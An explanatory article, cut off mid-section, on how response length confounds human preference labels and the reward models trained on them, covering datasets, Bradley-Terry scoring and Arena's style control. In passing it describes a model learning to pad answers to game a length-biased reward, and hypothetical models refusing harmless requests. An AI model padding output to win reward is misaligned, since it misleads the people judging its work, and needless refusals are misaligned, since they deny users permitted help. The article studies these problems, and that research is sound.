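# Response length as a confound in human preference labels

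## What does it mean for length to be a confound in preference labels?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers of large language models collect many of these labels and use them to train models to give the kind of answer people like. Raters tend to choose the longer response, but it is hard to tell why. A longer answer often contains more useful content, so a careful rater may well prefer it. A careless rater may also prefer it, either because the length is impressive or because they stopped reading before they reached a mistake. Length is therefore a confound, meaning a feature that varies with the one being studied (here, the quality of the content), which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

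### How a rater produces a label

compar:IA, a website that the French government opened to the public in October 2024, shows the procedure in its barest form. As Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, two language models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for the response he or she prefers. Only afterwards does the site reveal which models wrote them. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes from people whom nobody paid and who needed no account.

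Developers who pay for labels follow a more elaborate version of much the same process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, describes contracts in which the developer and a data vendor first agree on instructions for the raters, which are often intricate and full of priorities and corner cases. The rater then compares two responses, commonly on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". One early scale had eight points, with no midpoint for a tie. The developer still reduces the rating to a binary choice before training, which removes the distinction between a slight preference and a strong one. The response the rater preferred is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The length gap is the difference in length between them, measured in words or in tokens (the word fragments that a model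 processes and generates).

Lambert cautions that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. Both responses may be correct, or both may be wrong. The binary choice also doesn't record the rater's reason for making it.

A preference label often records only one person's judgement. In one of the datasets behind *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons have only one labeler. Some datasets have more, such as the two that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses: MultiPref has four raters for each pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. One person's judgement may also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines raters who had scored several similar prompts and responses in a dataset called PRISM, and counts two scores as conflicting if they are at least 15 points apart. The median rater gave conflicting scores on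 more than half of the similar pairs. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the responses, but the result is still a reason to doubt that one label shows a stable preference, for length or anything else.

### From labels to a reward model

Developers mostly use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. They need the reward model because no team of raters could judge every response the language model generates during training.

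Raters supply choices, though, and no scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each label, the quantity to bring down (the loss) is

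loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred)

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a rater prefers A. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.69.

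*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; a single number captures everything the rater cares about; and raters are interchangeable. The guide acknowledges that real labels often violate these assumptions. The last two matter most for length, because one score has to reflect both a response's useful content and its length, and a vote from someone who read both answers to the end counts as much as a vote from someone who glanced at them.

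### Why a rater might choose the longer answer

The simplest explanation is that the longer answer contains more of what the rater wanted. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality of a response into desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response, which grows with length. They argue that length affects judgements mainly through information mass. In their tests, responses that repeated the same text three times won less than half of their comparisons, although they were far longer than the originals. Detailed responses did better than ordinary ones, and concise responses did worse. These results fit the explanation, but the judge was GPT-4, so they don't establish whether it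 holds for people.

Alternatively, the rater may have missed the longer response's faults because they did not read all of it. Reading burden, the time and attention needed to read and check a response, rises with length, and volunteers and workers with a queue of tasks have good reason to limit it. Termignon and colleagues cannot observe how their visitors read, but they acknowledge that some may vote without reading both responses carefully, and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. Skimming alone explains only why the rater does not mark the longer response down for its faults. To prefer that response, the rater must also see something at a glance that they count in its favour.

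Raters may prefer longer responses because they seem to reflect more effort or knowledge. Kruger and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people judge a work's quality by how much effort it seems to have taken, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found this inference highly malleable. In its two experiments, the inference changed depending on whether participants were prompted to think that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Whether people apply the heuristic to text that a machine produces in seconds is a separate question.

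Apparent knowledge is a closer fit. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of the explanations that came with a model's answers. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers that came with an explanation to answers that didn't. When the model's answer was correct and came without sources, participants were right 78.2% of the time with an explanation and 67.2% without. When the model's answer was wrong, an explanation made them less accurate. Participants in both studies judged whether an answer was true, which is a different task from picking the better of two answers, but length could plausibly raise a rater's confidence in that task too.

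The remaining explanation is that raters favour longer answers because their instructions asked for detail, not because of their own taste. A rater who picks the fuller answer when the guidelines put completeness first is following instructions, so if the resulting labels favour length too much, the guidelines are at fault. This explanation hardly applies to compar:IA, where visitors bring their own prompts and vote for whatever they prefer. It is uncertain even for paid raters, since Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

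Several of these explanations can apply to the same rater, and only some of them imply that the rater made a mistake. Termignon and colleagues remark that many such effects are tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation errors. That seems a fair description of where the effects come from, but a common human tendency can still lead a rater to choose the worse answer.

### Thoroughness, verbosity and length bias

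Thoroughness adds content that the reader can use, such as a needed step, case or caveat, while verbosity adds words that give the reader nothing useful. Both make a response longer, and whether an addition is useful depends on the reader. For example, a beginner may need a safety warning that a professional doesn't. Thoroughness is also narrower than the information mass of Hu and colleagues, which includes information that doesn't help the reader, such as a paragraph on the history of the oven thermometer in a recipe.

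Length bias is the effect of length on a rater's choice when useful content stays the same. If two answers differ only in a paragraph of padding, raters without length bias would pick the padded one about half the time, or less often if the padding annoys them. If raters pick it 60% of the time, and nothing else about the presentation favours it, length is influencing their choices. Some authors call this "verbosity bias"; *AudioJudge* (2025), for instance, defines it as preferring longer responses when content is otherwise equal.

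Under this definition, a rater can choose the longer response nine times out of ten and have no length bias, provided the longer response was better nine times out of ten. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a similar standard for reward models. It aims to eliminate reward differences driven by length when correctness is fixed, and explicitly rejects the goal of neutrality towards length in all cases. Keeping content fixed is hard, partly because length can also be a mediator, meaning that better coverage makes a response longer and the added length affects the rater's judgement.

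### The same label in a good case and a bad one

Suppose a prompt asks how to tell when a roast chicken is safe to eat. The short answer, "Cook it until the thickest part reaches 74°C," is correct. Two raters each compare it with a different longer answer that begins with the same sentence, and both choose the longer one. The first rater's longer answer adds a caveat, "Keep the thermometer's tip off the bone, which can give a false reading." The second rater's adds, "Chicken is a popular choice, and clear juices also prove it is done." The first half of that addition is filler and the second half is false, since the juices can run clear before the meat is safe.

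| What the longer answer adds | Length gap | Label | Better answer for the cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful caveat | 13 words | Longer preferred | The longer one |
| Filler and an error | 13 words | Longer preferred | The short one |

Anyone who counts how often raters choose the longer response will get two out of two here. A cook who read the saved responses would immediately see how the two cases differ, but the label is the same in both, and a large dataset has far more pairs than anyone will reread.

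Even in the good case, the first rater may have valued the warning about the bone, or may have noticed only that one answer was more than twice as long as the other. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of automated judges, points out that when the longer response is also more complete, a preference for length alone and a preference for quality predict the same choice. The study therefore also uses pairs in which the longer response merely expands the shorter one, so a judge that cares about quality should call a tie or lean slightly towards the original. Three of the five models leaned towards the expansion, and the same three picked the complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time. These results come from models rather than people, but they show that a judge can recognise completeness and still favour padding. Evidence that a human rater recognises completeness would therefore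 not rule out a preference for padding.

### Why the difference matters to a developer

If every useful point in a set of labeled responses takes exactly 100 words, a reward model that gives 0.8 for each useful point and one that gives 0.8 for every 100 words will assign every label the same probability. They will therefore have the same loss, no matter how many more pairs of the same kind are collected. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

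The two reward models begin to differ once a language model writes responses to score well on them. The first gives no credit for padding, while the second adds 2.4 to a response's score for 300 words of it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase gives the padded version a 92% chance of beating the original. Training on the second model's score would therefore teach the language model to pad.

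Developers can also do harm by assuming that length is a confound and penalising it. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that fell in proportion to the number of tokens in the response. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. When they set the penalty to zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Part of the reason may be that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models score the result as confidence. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the harm might be smaller or larger elsewhere.

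A developer who finds that raters chose the longer response needs to know why before deciding what to do. If the guidelines asked for more detail than users want, rewriting them may be enough. If raters are skimming, they may need more time for each pair. Neither change would obviously help if raters read everything and still mistake length for knowledge. And if the longer answers were better, a length penalty would remove content that the raters were right to want.

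## How often do human raters choose the longer response, and by how much?

In most datasets that researchers have measured, the responses raters choose are longer than the ones they reject, but the size of the difference varies a great deal. In one large dataset, the chosen response is only about three words longer on average, while in a test with language-model specialists, deliberately brief answers won only about one comparison in nine. The advantage of longer responses shrinks, and may reverse, once responses become very long.

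Two common measures of the association between length and choice can give very different impressions of the same labels. The win share is the percentage of pairs in which the rater chose the longer response, and it would be about 50% if length and choice were unrelated. The mean length gap is the average length of the chosen responses minus the average length of the rejected ones. Suppose that in 100 pairs, raters choose the longer response 70 times, always with a gap of 20 words, and the shorter response 30 times, always with a gap of 40 words. The win share is 70%, but the mean length gap is only 2 words, because the 30 larger gaps nearly cancel the 70 smaller ones.

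### Lengths in the public datasets

The three-word difference comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, count 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. The chosen responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. In words, the chosen responses are longer by 2.87 on average. The difference is close to zero in most pairs and very large in a few. As the example above shows, with a mean difference this small, raters could still choose the longer response in well over 50% of pairs, or in less than 50%.

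The averages of 956 and 940 characters probably include text that the two responses share. Each entry in HH-RLHF is a whole conversation, and in the examples that Oprea and Bâra print, the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the assistant's last reply. In one example, a user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The chosen reply is 50 words long and suggests deep breaths and mindfulness instead, while the rejected reply is 20 words long, welcomes the drinking and asks a question. The chosen reply is two and a half times as long, but counting the roughly 120 words of earlier conversation in both versions makes the chosen one only about a fifth longer. Including shared text doesn't change the difference in words, but it understates how large that difference is relative to the length of the replies.

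Adding response length slightly improves predictions of the labels in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra trained several models to predict which response the rater chose. The best one was right on 72% of pairs from the text alone, and on 75% when also given the length of each response. A toxicity score helped more, raising the figure to 78%. The text already carries some information about its own length, so the three-point gain may understate how well length predicts the choice.

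Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets that are popular on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They interpret this as a length bias in human labeling, but the evidence is weaker than the number 14 suggests, because some of the datasets don't consist of human choices and some overlap. One is a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4's answers replace the preferred responses, so any length gap may reflect how GPT-4 writes. Another takes its labels from a reward model. Two are cleaned versions of the same collection, and others merge existing datasets. Still, the list includes large sets of human judgements, such as 19,578 comparisons from the WebGPT project, where people scored answers to questions, and 385,000 preferences between answers that people wrote on Reddit.

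### How the advantage changes as responses get longer

The longer response's win share can differ greatly between pairs with small and large length gaps, and a single figure for a whole dataset can hide this. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the longer response won at different length gaps. The study used 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, on health, finance and local culture, and collected answers of up to 300 words from 30 models, with 12 to 20 models per language. Three native speakers judged each of the 21,690 pairs on their smartphones. They worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. They could call a tie, and they recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The majority vote decided the result, and three different votes counted as a tie.

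The longer answer had a slight advantage, which grew with the length gap up to 100 words and then shrank. Watts and colleagues give a figure only for GPT-4, which judged the same pairs and chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words. They describe people as slightly more inclined towards longer answers than GPT-4, so the human share was probably a little above 60%. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Answer order had little effect on the verdicts, which stayed the same more than 90% of the time when Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of the pairs with the answers swapped.

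Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found a similar bend in ratings of single responses. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the original sources. Raters saw two texts at a time but scored each separately, and each text's score was the average of four ratings. A different group marked errors such as repetition, irrelevant material and false statements.

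Ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. Hosking and colleagues do not say at how many words the fall began, and they attribute only part of it to repetition. Participants also marked more factual errors in short and long texts than in medium-length ones. The researchers' plot combines three tasks, and part of the curve may reflect differences between them, since a good news summary is usually shorter than a good how-to guide.

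Participants' error marks may be unreliable. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in a cautious or a confident tone, then checked a sample of the responses for errors. Among responses written without a style instruction, participants marked 4.3% as containing a factual error, while the researchers found errors in 20.3% of those they checked. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, and the researchers found errors in 12.5% of those they checked. But participants marked errors in 7.1% of the cautious responses, more than in the ordinary ones, and gave them the lowest quality ratings. Models told to be cautious also refused far more requests, so length was only one of several differences.

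### What it means for the curve to turn down

The downturns in the two curves mean different things. Watts and colleagues measured how often the longer answer won, and as long as that share stays above 50%, it can fall while the longer answer still wins most comparisons. Hosking and colleagues measured average quality, so a fall there means that people rated the longest texts worse than somewhat shorter ones.

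In both cases, a single number describes the relation poorly. A straight line fitted to all the data would tend to understate how well moderately long responses do and overstate how well the longest ones do. A bend in the curve also counts against raters simply picking the longer response, since they should then favour it at least as strongly when the gap is large and easy to see. But a rater who likes length only up to a point would also produce a bend, so it doesn't prove that raters were judging the content.

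Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers in their study contained gibberish, because many models write Indian languages poorly. The mix of models may also have mattered. With a cap of 300 words, a gap of more than 100 words means one model wrote much more than the other, so particular pairs of models probably produced many of the largest gaps. If the wordier models in those pairs were also the weaker ones, longer answers would win less often at large gaps even if raters' attitude to length stayed the same.

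The turning point can also come much later. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five length bands and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time. The win rate rose to 71% for answers averaging 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913. The judge was again GPT-4, so the percentages may not hold for people. But the win rate kept rising well past a gap of 100 words when a fluent model was writing in English, so the 100-word mark from the Indian-language pairs is a poor guide to other datasets.

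### Differences between tasks, languages and raters

Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models compare GPT-4's answers. They split 805 general instructions into eight parts and gave each part to five participants. GPT-4's answers won only 10.8% of comparisons with its ordinary answers when it was told to be concise, and 61.6% when it was told to be detailed. An ordinary answer compared with itself would win half the time, so asking for brevity lowered the win rate by about 39 percentage points, while asking for detail raised it by only about 12. This is consistent with the advantage of length levelling off as answers get longer, although the instructions also changed what the answers covered.

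Participants also chose detailed answers more often than concise ones when other models wrote them. Against the same ordinary GPT-4 answers, concise answers from Llama 3 70B won 5.7% of the time and detailed ones 46.1%. For Qwen1.5 72B, the figures were 9.2% and 45.5%.

| Responses | Who rated | Task | Typical length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Chat, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness | Chosen 956 characters, rejected 940, probably including shared conversation | Chosen responses 2.87 words longer on average; win share unknown |
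| Answers in ten Indian languages | Native speakers, three per pair | Questions on health, finance and culture | Up to 300 words | Longer answer probably won just over 60% at gaps of 40 to 100 words, and less often beyond that |
| GPT-4's detailed answers against its ordinary ones | Language-model specialists | General instructions | Ordinary answers averaged 364 words | Detailed answers won 61.6% |
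| GPT-4's concise answers against its ordinary ones | Language-model specialists | General instructions | Ordinary answers averaged 364 words | Concise answers won 10.8% |
| Summaries, product descriptions and guides | English speakers on Prolific | Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | Varied with the task | Ratings rose with length, then fell |

The rows in this table differ in several respects at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Inexperienced raters aren't the only ones who lean towards longer answers. Specialists preferred GPT-4's detailed answers, and the Karya workers, most of whom had never worked with text from a language model before, preferred longer ones. The two groups judged different answers to different questions, so we don't know which leans further.

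The task probably accounts for some of the contrast with HH-RLHF. Many of that dataset's prompts invite a harmful answer, and a short refusal may be the better response to those. Even ordinary requests vary in how much text they call for. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt asking whether a tweet is offensive, for which GPT-4 preferred an answer of roughly 600 words and people preferred one of roughly 200. People may not favor the wordier answer to programming questions either. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones only 39% of the time, though Kabir and colleagues attributed those preferences for ChatGPT to its verbose, chatty style.

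There is less evidence on how the preference for length varies by language. Watts and colleagues show one overall curve for their ten languages, which may hide differences between them. Raters told them that answers in Odia and Tamil had many grammatical errors and were hard to read, so raters might like extra length less in those languages than in languages the models write well.

### Whether voters still favour longer answers

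All the win shares above come from responses written in 2024 or earlier, and models have since become much more capable. Newer figures could come from public voting sites such as Arena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena), where visitors compare two anonymous models much as they do on compar:IA. In 2025 Arena published Arena Human Preference 140K, a dataset of about 140,000 votes. Anyone can download it and count how often the longer response won, which is a simpler measure than Arena's published rankings, which use regression to adjust for style.

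In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs from the 140K release in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. On average, the models' preferences matched the voters' on only 33% of the pairs, with a range from 20% to 51%. Arena voters evidently do sometimes reject the style that reward models favour. The test doesn't measure how often they do so, because Liu and colleagues selected the pairs for that conflict. It also isn't specific to length, since style includes other features.

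The compar:IA votes continue into 2026 and cover 104 models, with about 89% of the data in French. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, even when the information is no better. They also suspect that slow responses lose votes, which could put long answers at a disadvantage because they take longer to generate. They don't report how often longer answers win, but they have published the conversations and votes, so other researchers could calculate it.

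A new count would need to consider the length of both responses and the gap between them. An extra 100 words doubles a 100-word answer but adds only an eighth to an 800-word one, where a voter may barely notice the difference. If most answers are now past the length at which ratings start to fall, the longer answer's advantage may have shrunk or disappeared. But if newer models repeat themselves less, ratings may now start to fall at a greater length, and longer answers may still be winning. Comparing the longer answer's win share at similar lengths in the earliest and latest compar:IA votes would help distinguish these possibilities.

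## Why does a longer chosen response not prove that raters are biased?

Suppose a new count of Arena or compar:IA votes showed that the longer response won 62% of the time. This could happen whether raters strongly preferred longer responses or never noticed length at all. Raters could also be biased even if the longer response won only 50% of the time. To interpret the count, we need to know why one response in each pair was longer, and whether the same cause also made it better.

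### What affects length, and what affects the label

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagram for a preference label needs five parts: the prompt, the model, the content of the response, its length, and the label.

The prompt affects both the content and the length of a response. A request for a week of dinner recipes calls for different content than a question about a bus timetable, and more words. The model also affects both, because a stronger model gets more right, and a model may routinely restate the question or close with a summary, which adds words on any subject. Content affects length, since a caveat or an extra step adds words, and it also affects the label, because raters notice at least some of what a response gets right or wrong.

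The dispute is over length bias, the direct effect of length on the label. It may combine several effects, such as raters trusting an answer that looks knowledgeable, missing errors near the end of a long text, and getting irritated by padding. Some of these work in opposite directions, so the average effect could be close to zero even if length sways many individual choices.

Chosen responses can be longer on average even if length has no effect on raters' choices. Content can make a response both longer and more likely to win, so length and winning are correlated although neither causes the other. If length does affect the choice, it becomes a mediator, meaning that content affects the choice partly by changing the length. A response with a useful caveat can then win a vote solely because the caveat made it longer, even if the rater never read the caveat. That rater's label is correct,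 but only because length happened to indicate the better response.

Content and the model's habits also both affect length, which complicates comparisons between responses of equal length. For example, one model might add 50 words of introduction and summary to every answer, while a terser model adds neither. If their usual answers contain the same 200 words of substance, the wordy model's answer has 250 words and the terser model's has 200. But if we compare only 200-word answers, the wordy model's contain only 150 words of substance. Raters who care only about substance will then prefer the terser model, although they would have no preference between the models' usual answers.

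### A 62% win share without any bias

Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts, and the raters ignore length. They choose the stronger model's answer in 70% of pairs. That model's answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and it is no more likely to be chosen when it is longer than when it is shorter.

| | Stronger model wins | Weaker model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answer is longer | 56 pairs | 24 pairs |
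| Weaker model's answer is longer | 14 pairs | 6 pairs |

The longer answer wins in 56 pairs when the stronger model wrote it and in 6 pairs when the weaker model did. The win share is therefore

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The raters in Watts and colleagues' study of Indian languages probably chose the longer answer at about this rate when the gap was 40 to 100 words. Differences between the study's models could account for part of that result, but we can't determine how large a part from the win share alone.

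The table contains a clue that length played no role. The stronger model wins 70% of pairs both when its answer is longer (56 of 80) and when it is shorter (14 of 20). But only someone who knows which model wrote each response can make this check.

### A 50% win share that hides a bias

Suppose the shorter answer is better in 70% of pairs, perhaps because the questions are simple and the longer answers mostly add padding. Careful raters who ignore length identify the better answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, they would choose the longer answer in 24 of the 30 where it is better and, by mistake, in 14 of the 70 where it is worse, for a total of 38. If the actual raters chose the longer answer in 50% of pairs, something moved at least 12 labels in every 100 towards the longer answer.

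The effect on accuracy depends on which labels moved. If all 12 went from a better short answer to a worse long one, the raters' accuracy would fall from 80% to 68%. But careful raters also choose the shorter answer in 6 pairs where the longer one is better. A pull towards length could correct those 6 mistakes and introduce 6 new ones, leaving accuracy at 80%. A developer who checked only accuracy would then miss the bias.

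Both examples follow the same rule. If the longer answer is better in a share q of the pairs, and raters who ignore length are right in a share r, the longer answer's expected win share is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

| How often the longer answer is better | Expected win share if raters are right 80% of the time | If they are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
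| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

The fair benchmark is therefore the expected share, which equals 50% only if the longer answer is better half the time or raters are guessing. The right-hand column also shows that less accurate raters produce win shares closer to 50%, so a share near 50% may reflect poor judgement as easily as indifference to length.

It is hard to find out how often the longer answer really is better. The labels can't show this, because they may be biased themselves. Someone else has to assess the answers, and that person may also prefer longer ones. The rule also assumes that raters are equally accurate whether the better answer is long or short, which may be untrue if errors are harder to spot in long texts.

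### Refusals, cut-off answers and instructions

A small group of pairs can produce most of the association between length and choice. Suppose that in 20 out of 100 pairs, one model refuses a harmless request in 15 words while the other answers it in 215. Raters sensibly choose the answer every time. In the remaining 80 pairs, length has no relation to choice, so raters choose the longer response in 40, and the chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average. Across all 100 pairs, raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, and chosen responses are 40 words longer on average, entirely because of the refusals. If those 20 requests were harmful and raters rightly preferred the refusal, they would choose the longer response only 40% of the time. A dataset with both kinds of request could show almost no association even though length and quality are closely related within each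 kind.

Cut-off answers can also raise or lower the number of times the longer response is chosen. If a technical fault stops an answer after two sentences, it is short and incomplete, so choosing the longer answer doesn't indicate bias. But when a model reaches its output limit halfway through an explanation, the incomplete answer may be the longer one.

Guidelines can require qualities that make responses longer. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained a small language model on answers that experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law had written or approved. They compared its responses to 150 new questions with those of a baseline model trained without those answers. Three senior scholars judged every pair without knowing which model wrote which response. They preferred the newly trained model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline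 in 14.4%, and called the rest ties or joint failures.

The preferred model, which was newly trained, also wrote longer answers. They averaged 340 words, against 152 for the baseline, and were longer than the baseline's on 79% of the questions. In judgements with a winner, the correlation between the length difference and the newly trained model winning was 0.355.

The scholars had reasons to prefer fuller answers. Their instructions listed completeness and quality of reasoning among six criteria, below factual correctness, consistency with the framework and faithfulness to the question. The framework called for enough context and, where relevant, for distinguishing between scholarly positions, which is hard to do briefly. When experts reviewed inadequate answers from the study's models, they commonly complained that the answers left out a distinction the question needed. Sencar and colleagues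 therefore argue that some of the extra length was an intended result of the training, but they acknowledge that verbosity may have contributed separately.

A second version of the model, which also learned from preference pairs, provides a partial check on whether writing longer answers brings more wins. It wrote the longer answer even more often, on 89% of the questions, but beat the baseline slightly less often, in 45.8% of judgements. Sencar and colleagues also argue that length can't explain the scholars' choices between the two trained versions, because their average answer lengths are nearly equal, at 340 and 335 words. That argument is weaker because raters compare individual answers, and two models with the same average can still differ greatly in length on a given question.

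### Adding length to the regression

Statisticians often handle a confound by measuring it and including it in a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each of several features contributes to an outcome. LMSYS (2024), in *Does style matter?*, did this with the votes on Arena, which the group ran at the time. It started from the Bradley-Terry model, here with one score for each language model instead of one for each response, and added the length gap:

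P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gz))

In this formula, a and b are the scores of the models that wrote responses A and B, z is the length gap, and the coefficient g measures how strongly the gap predicts the vote. If g is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The regression fits the model scores and g together. Arena can then rank the models by their scores, which exclude the effect that the regression attributes to length.

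LMSYS measured the gap relative to the combined length of the two responses:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two responses by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore matters little between responses of 500 and 520 tokens (about 0.02) but a lot between responses of 20 and 40 (0.33). LMSYS then normalised these values and did the same for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

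The length coefficient was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). LMSYS don't specify the normalisation. If it sets the standard deviation to 1, as is common, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models are otherwise equal.

When LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting sometimes mattered more than length. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but only to 14th when they controlled for length alone.

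In the 62% example above, the stronger model wins 70% of the time whether its answer is longer or shorter, so a regression that controls for which model wrote each answer would correctly give length a coefficient of zero. Without that control, the same regression would attribute the stronger model's advantage to length.

Longer responses may win real votes partly because stronger models write more. In a personal blog post, ascl1u analysed Arena's dataset of 140,000 votes and found that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in contests between evenly matched models. We would expect such a drop if this explanation were right. However, the post hasn't been peer reviewed, and formatting became a better predictor in the same contests, so the drop is at most weak evidence.

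In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression, and the length coefficient was 0.2381, still several times larger than any other. The slight fall from 0.249 doesn't show that voters' preference for length weakened, because the two regressions include different features. Style control is still part of the rating system, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and Arena has released the code as an open-source package.

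Arena added two more features to the regression on 12 May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It had been turning some ordinary chats into contests between two random models. Voters in these contests favoured the response on the left and models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Each new feature covers one of these tendencies. The changelog's entries from then until early October list no change to the length and formatting features.

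If a website randomly assigns responses to the left or right side, neither the model nor the prompt affects which side a response appears on, and the side can't improve the content. A coefficient for position therefore measures bias. But a coefficient for length can also reflect raters' preference for the content, because content affects how long a response is.

### How adjustment can remove thoroughness

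A regression can attribute the effect of a feature it omits to one it includes. When LMSYS's regression included formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Longer responses tend to have more lists, so the first coefficient had included some of the effect of length. The regression still has no measure of useful content, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of content.

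Giving each model its own score solves only part of this problem. The score reflects the average quality of the model's answers, but its answers to some prompts may be longer because they contain more useful content. LMSYS give the example of an answer that works through the steps of a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better. LMSYS describe their analysis as observational for this reason, and warn that length and substance may still be correlated in ways it doesn't account for.

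Suppose, as before, that every useful point takes 100 words. Suppose also that raters ignore length and that each point adds 0.8 to an answer's score. One model usually makes one more point than its rival, although the difference varies from prompt to prompt. When it is one point ahead, it wins 69% of the time. Length predicts these votes exactly as well as the points do, so the regression would assign 0.8 to every 100 words. It would then give the two models equal scores, removing the more thorough model's entire lead even though the raters had no length bias.

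The equal scores are correct, but only for answers of equal length, which would contain equal numbers of points and give neither model an advantage. Someone choosing between the models as they are would want to know that one of them covers more. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where additional tokens may be redundant or may contain useful reasoning and detail.

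Adjusting for length can also leave bias in place. If one model's answers are always longer than its rivals' by the same proportion, z is the same in all its contests. The regression then can't separate the votes the model wins through length from those it wins through ability, and the model's score may include both.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard, also based on people's votes, that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time. A long response can take longer to load, and waiting may annoy the user. If so, adjusting for loading time removes that effect of length on votes from the length coefficient. Length coefficients from Scale AI and Arena may therefore measure somewhat different things, even if their users have the same tastes.

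### An adjustment for an automated judge

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction a few months before Arena did. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a language model judges each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline. To estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts its choices from the length difference and other features, then recalculated the predictions with the length difference set to zero. They treated length as a mediator, so the correction deliberately removes any effect that content has on the judge's choice by making an answer longer.

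The correction brought the test's ranking of models closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order. This is good evidence that the correction made the automated judge a better stand-in for Arena's voters, but it doesn't show that the voters were free of length bias, because Arena's main ranking didn't yet adjust for length.

Hu and colleagues compared the corrected figures with human choices. They again matched GPT-4's ordinary answers against its concise and detailed ones, and also against answers to a third instruction, "Quality Enhancement", which asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

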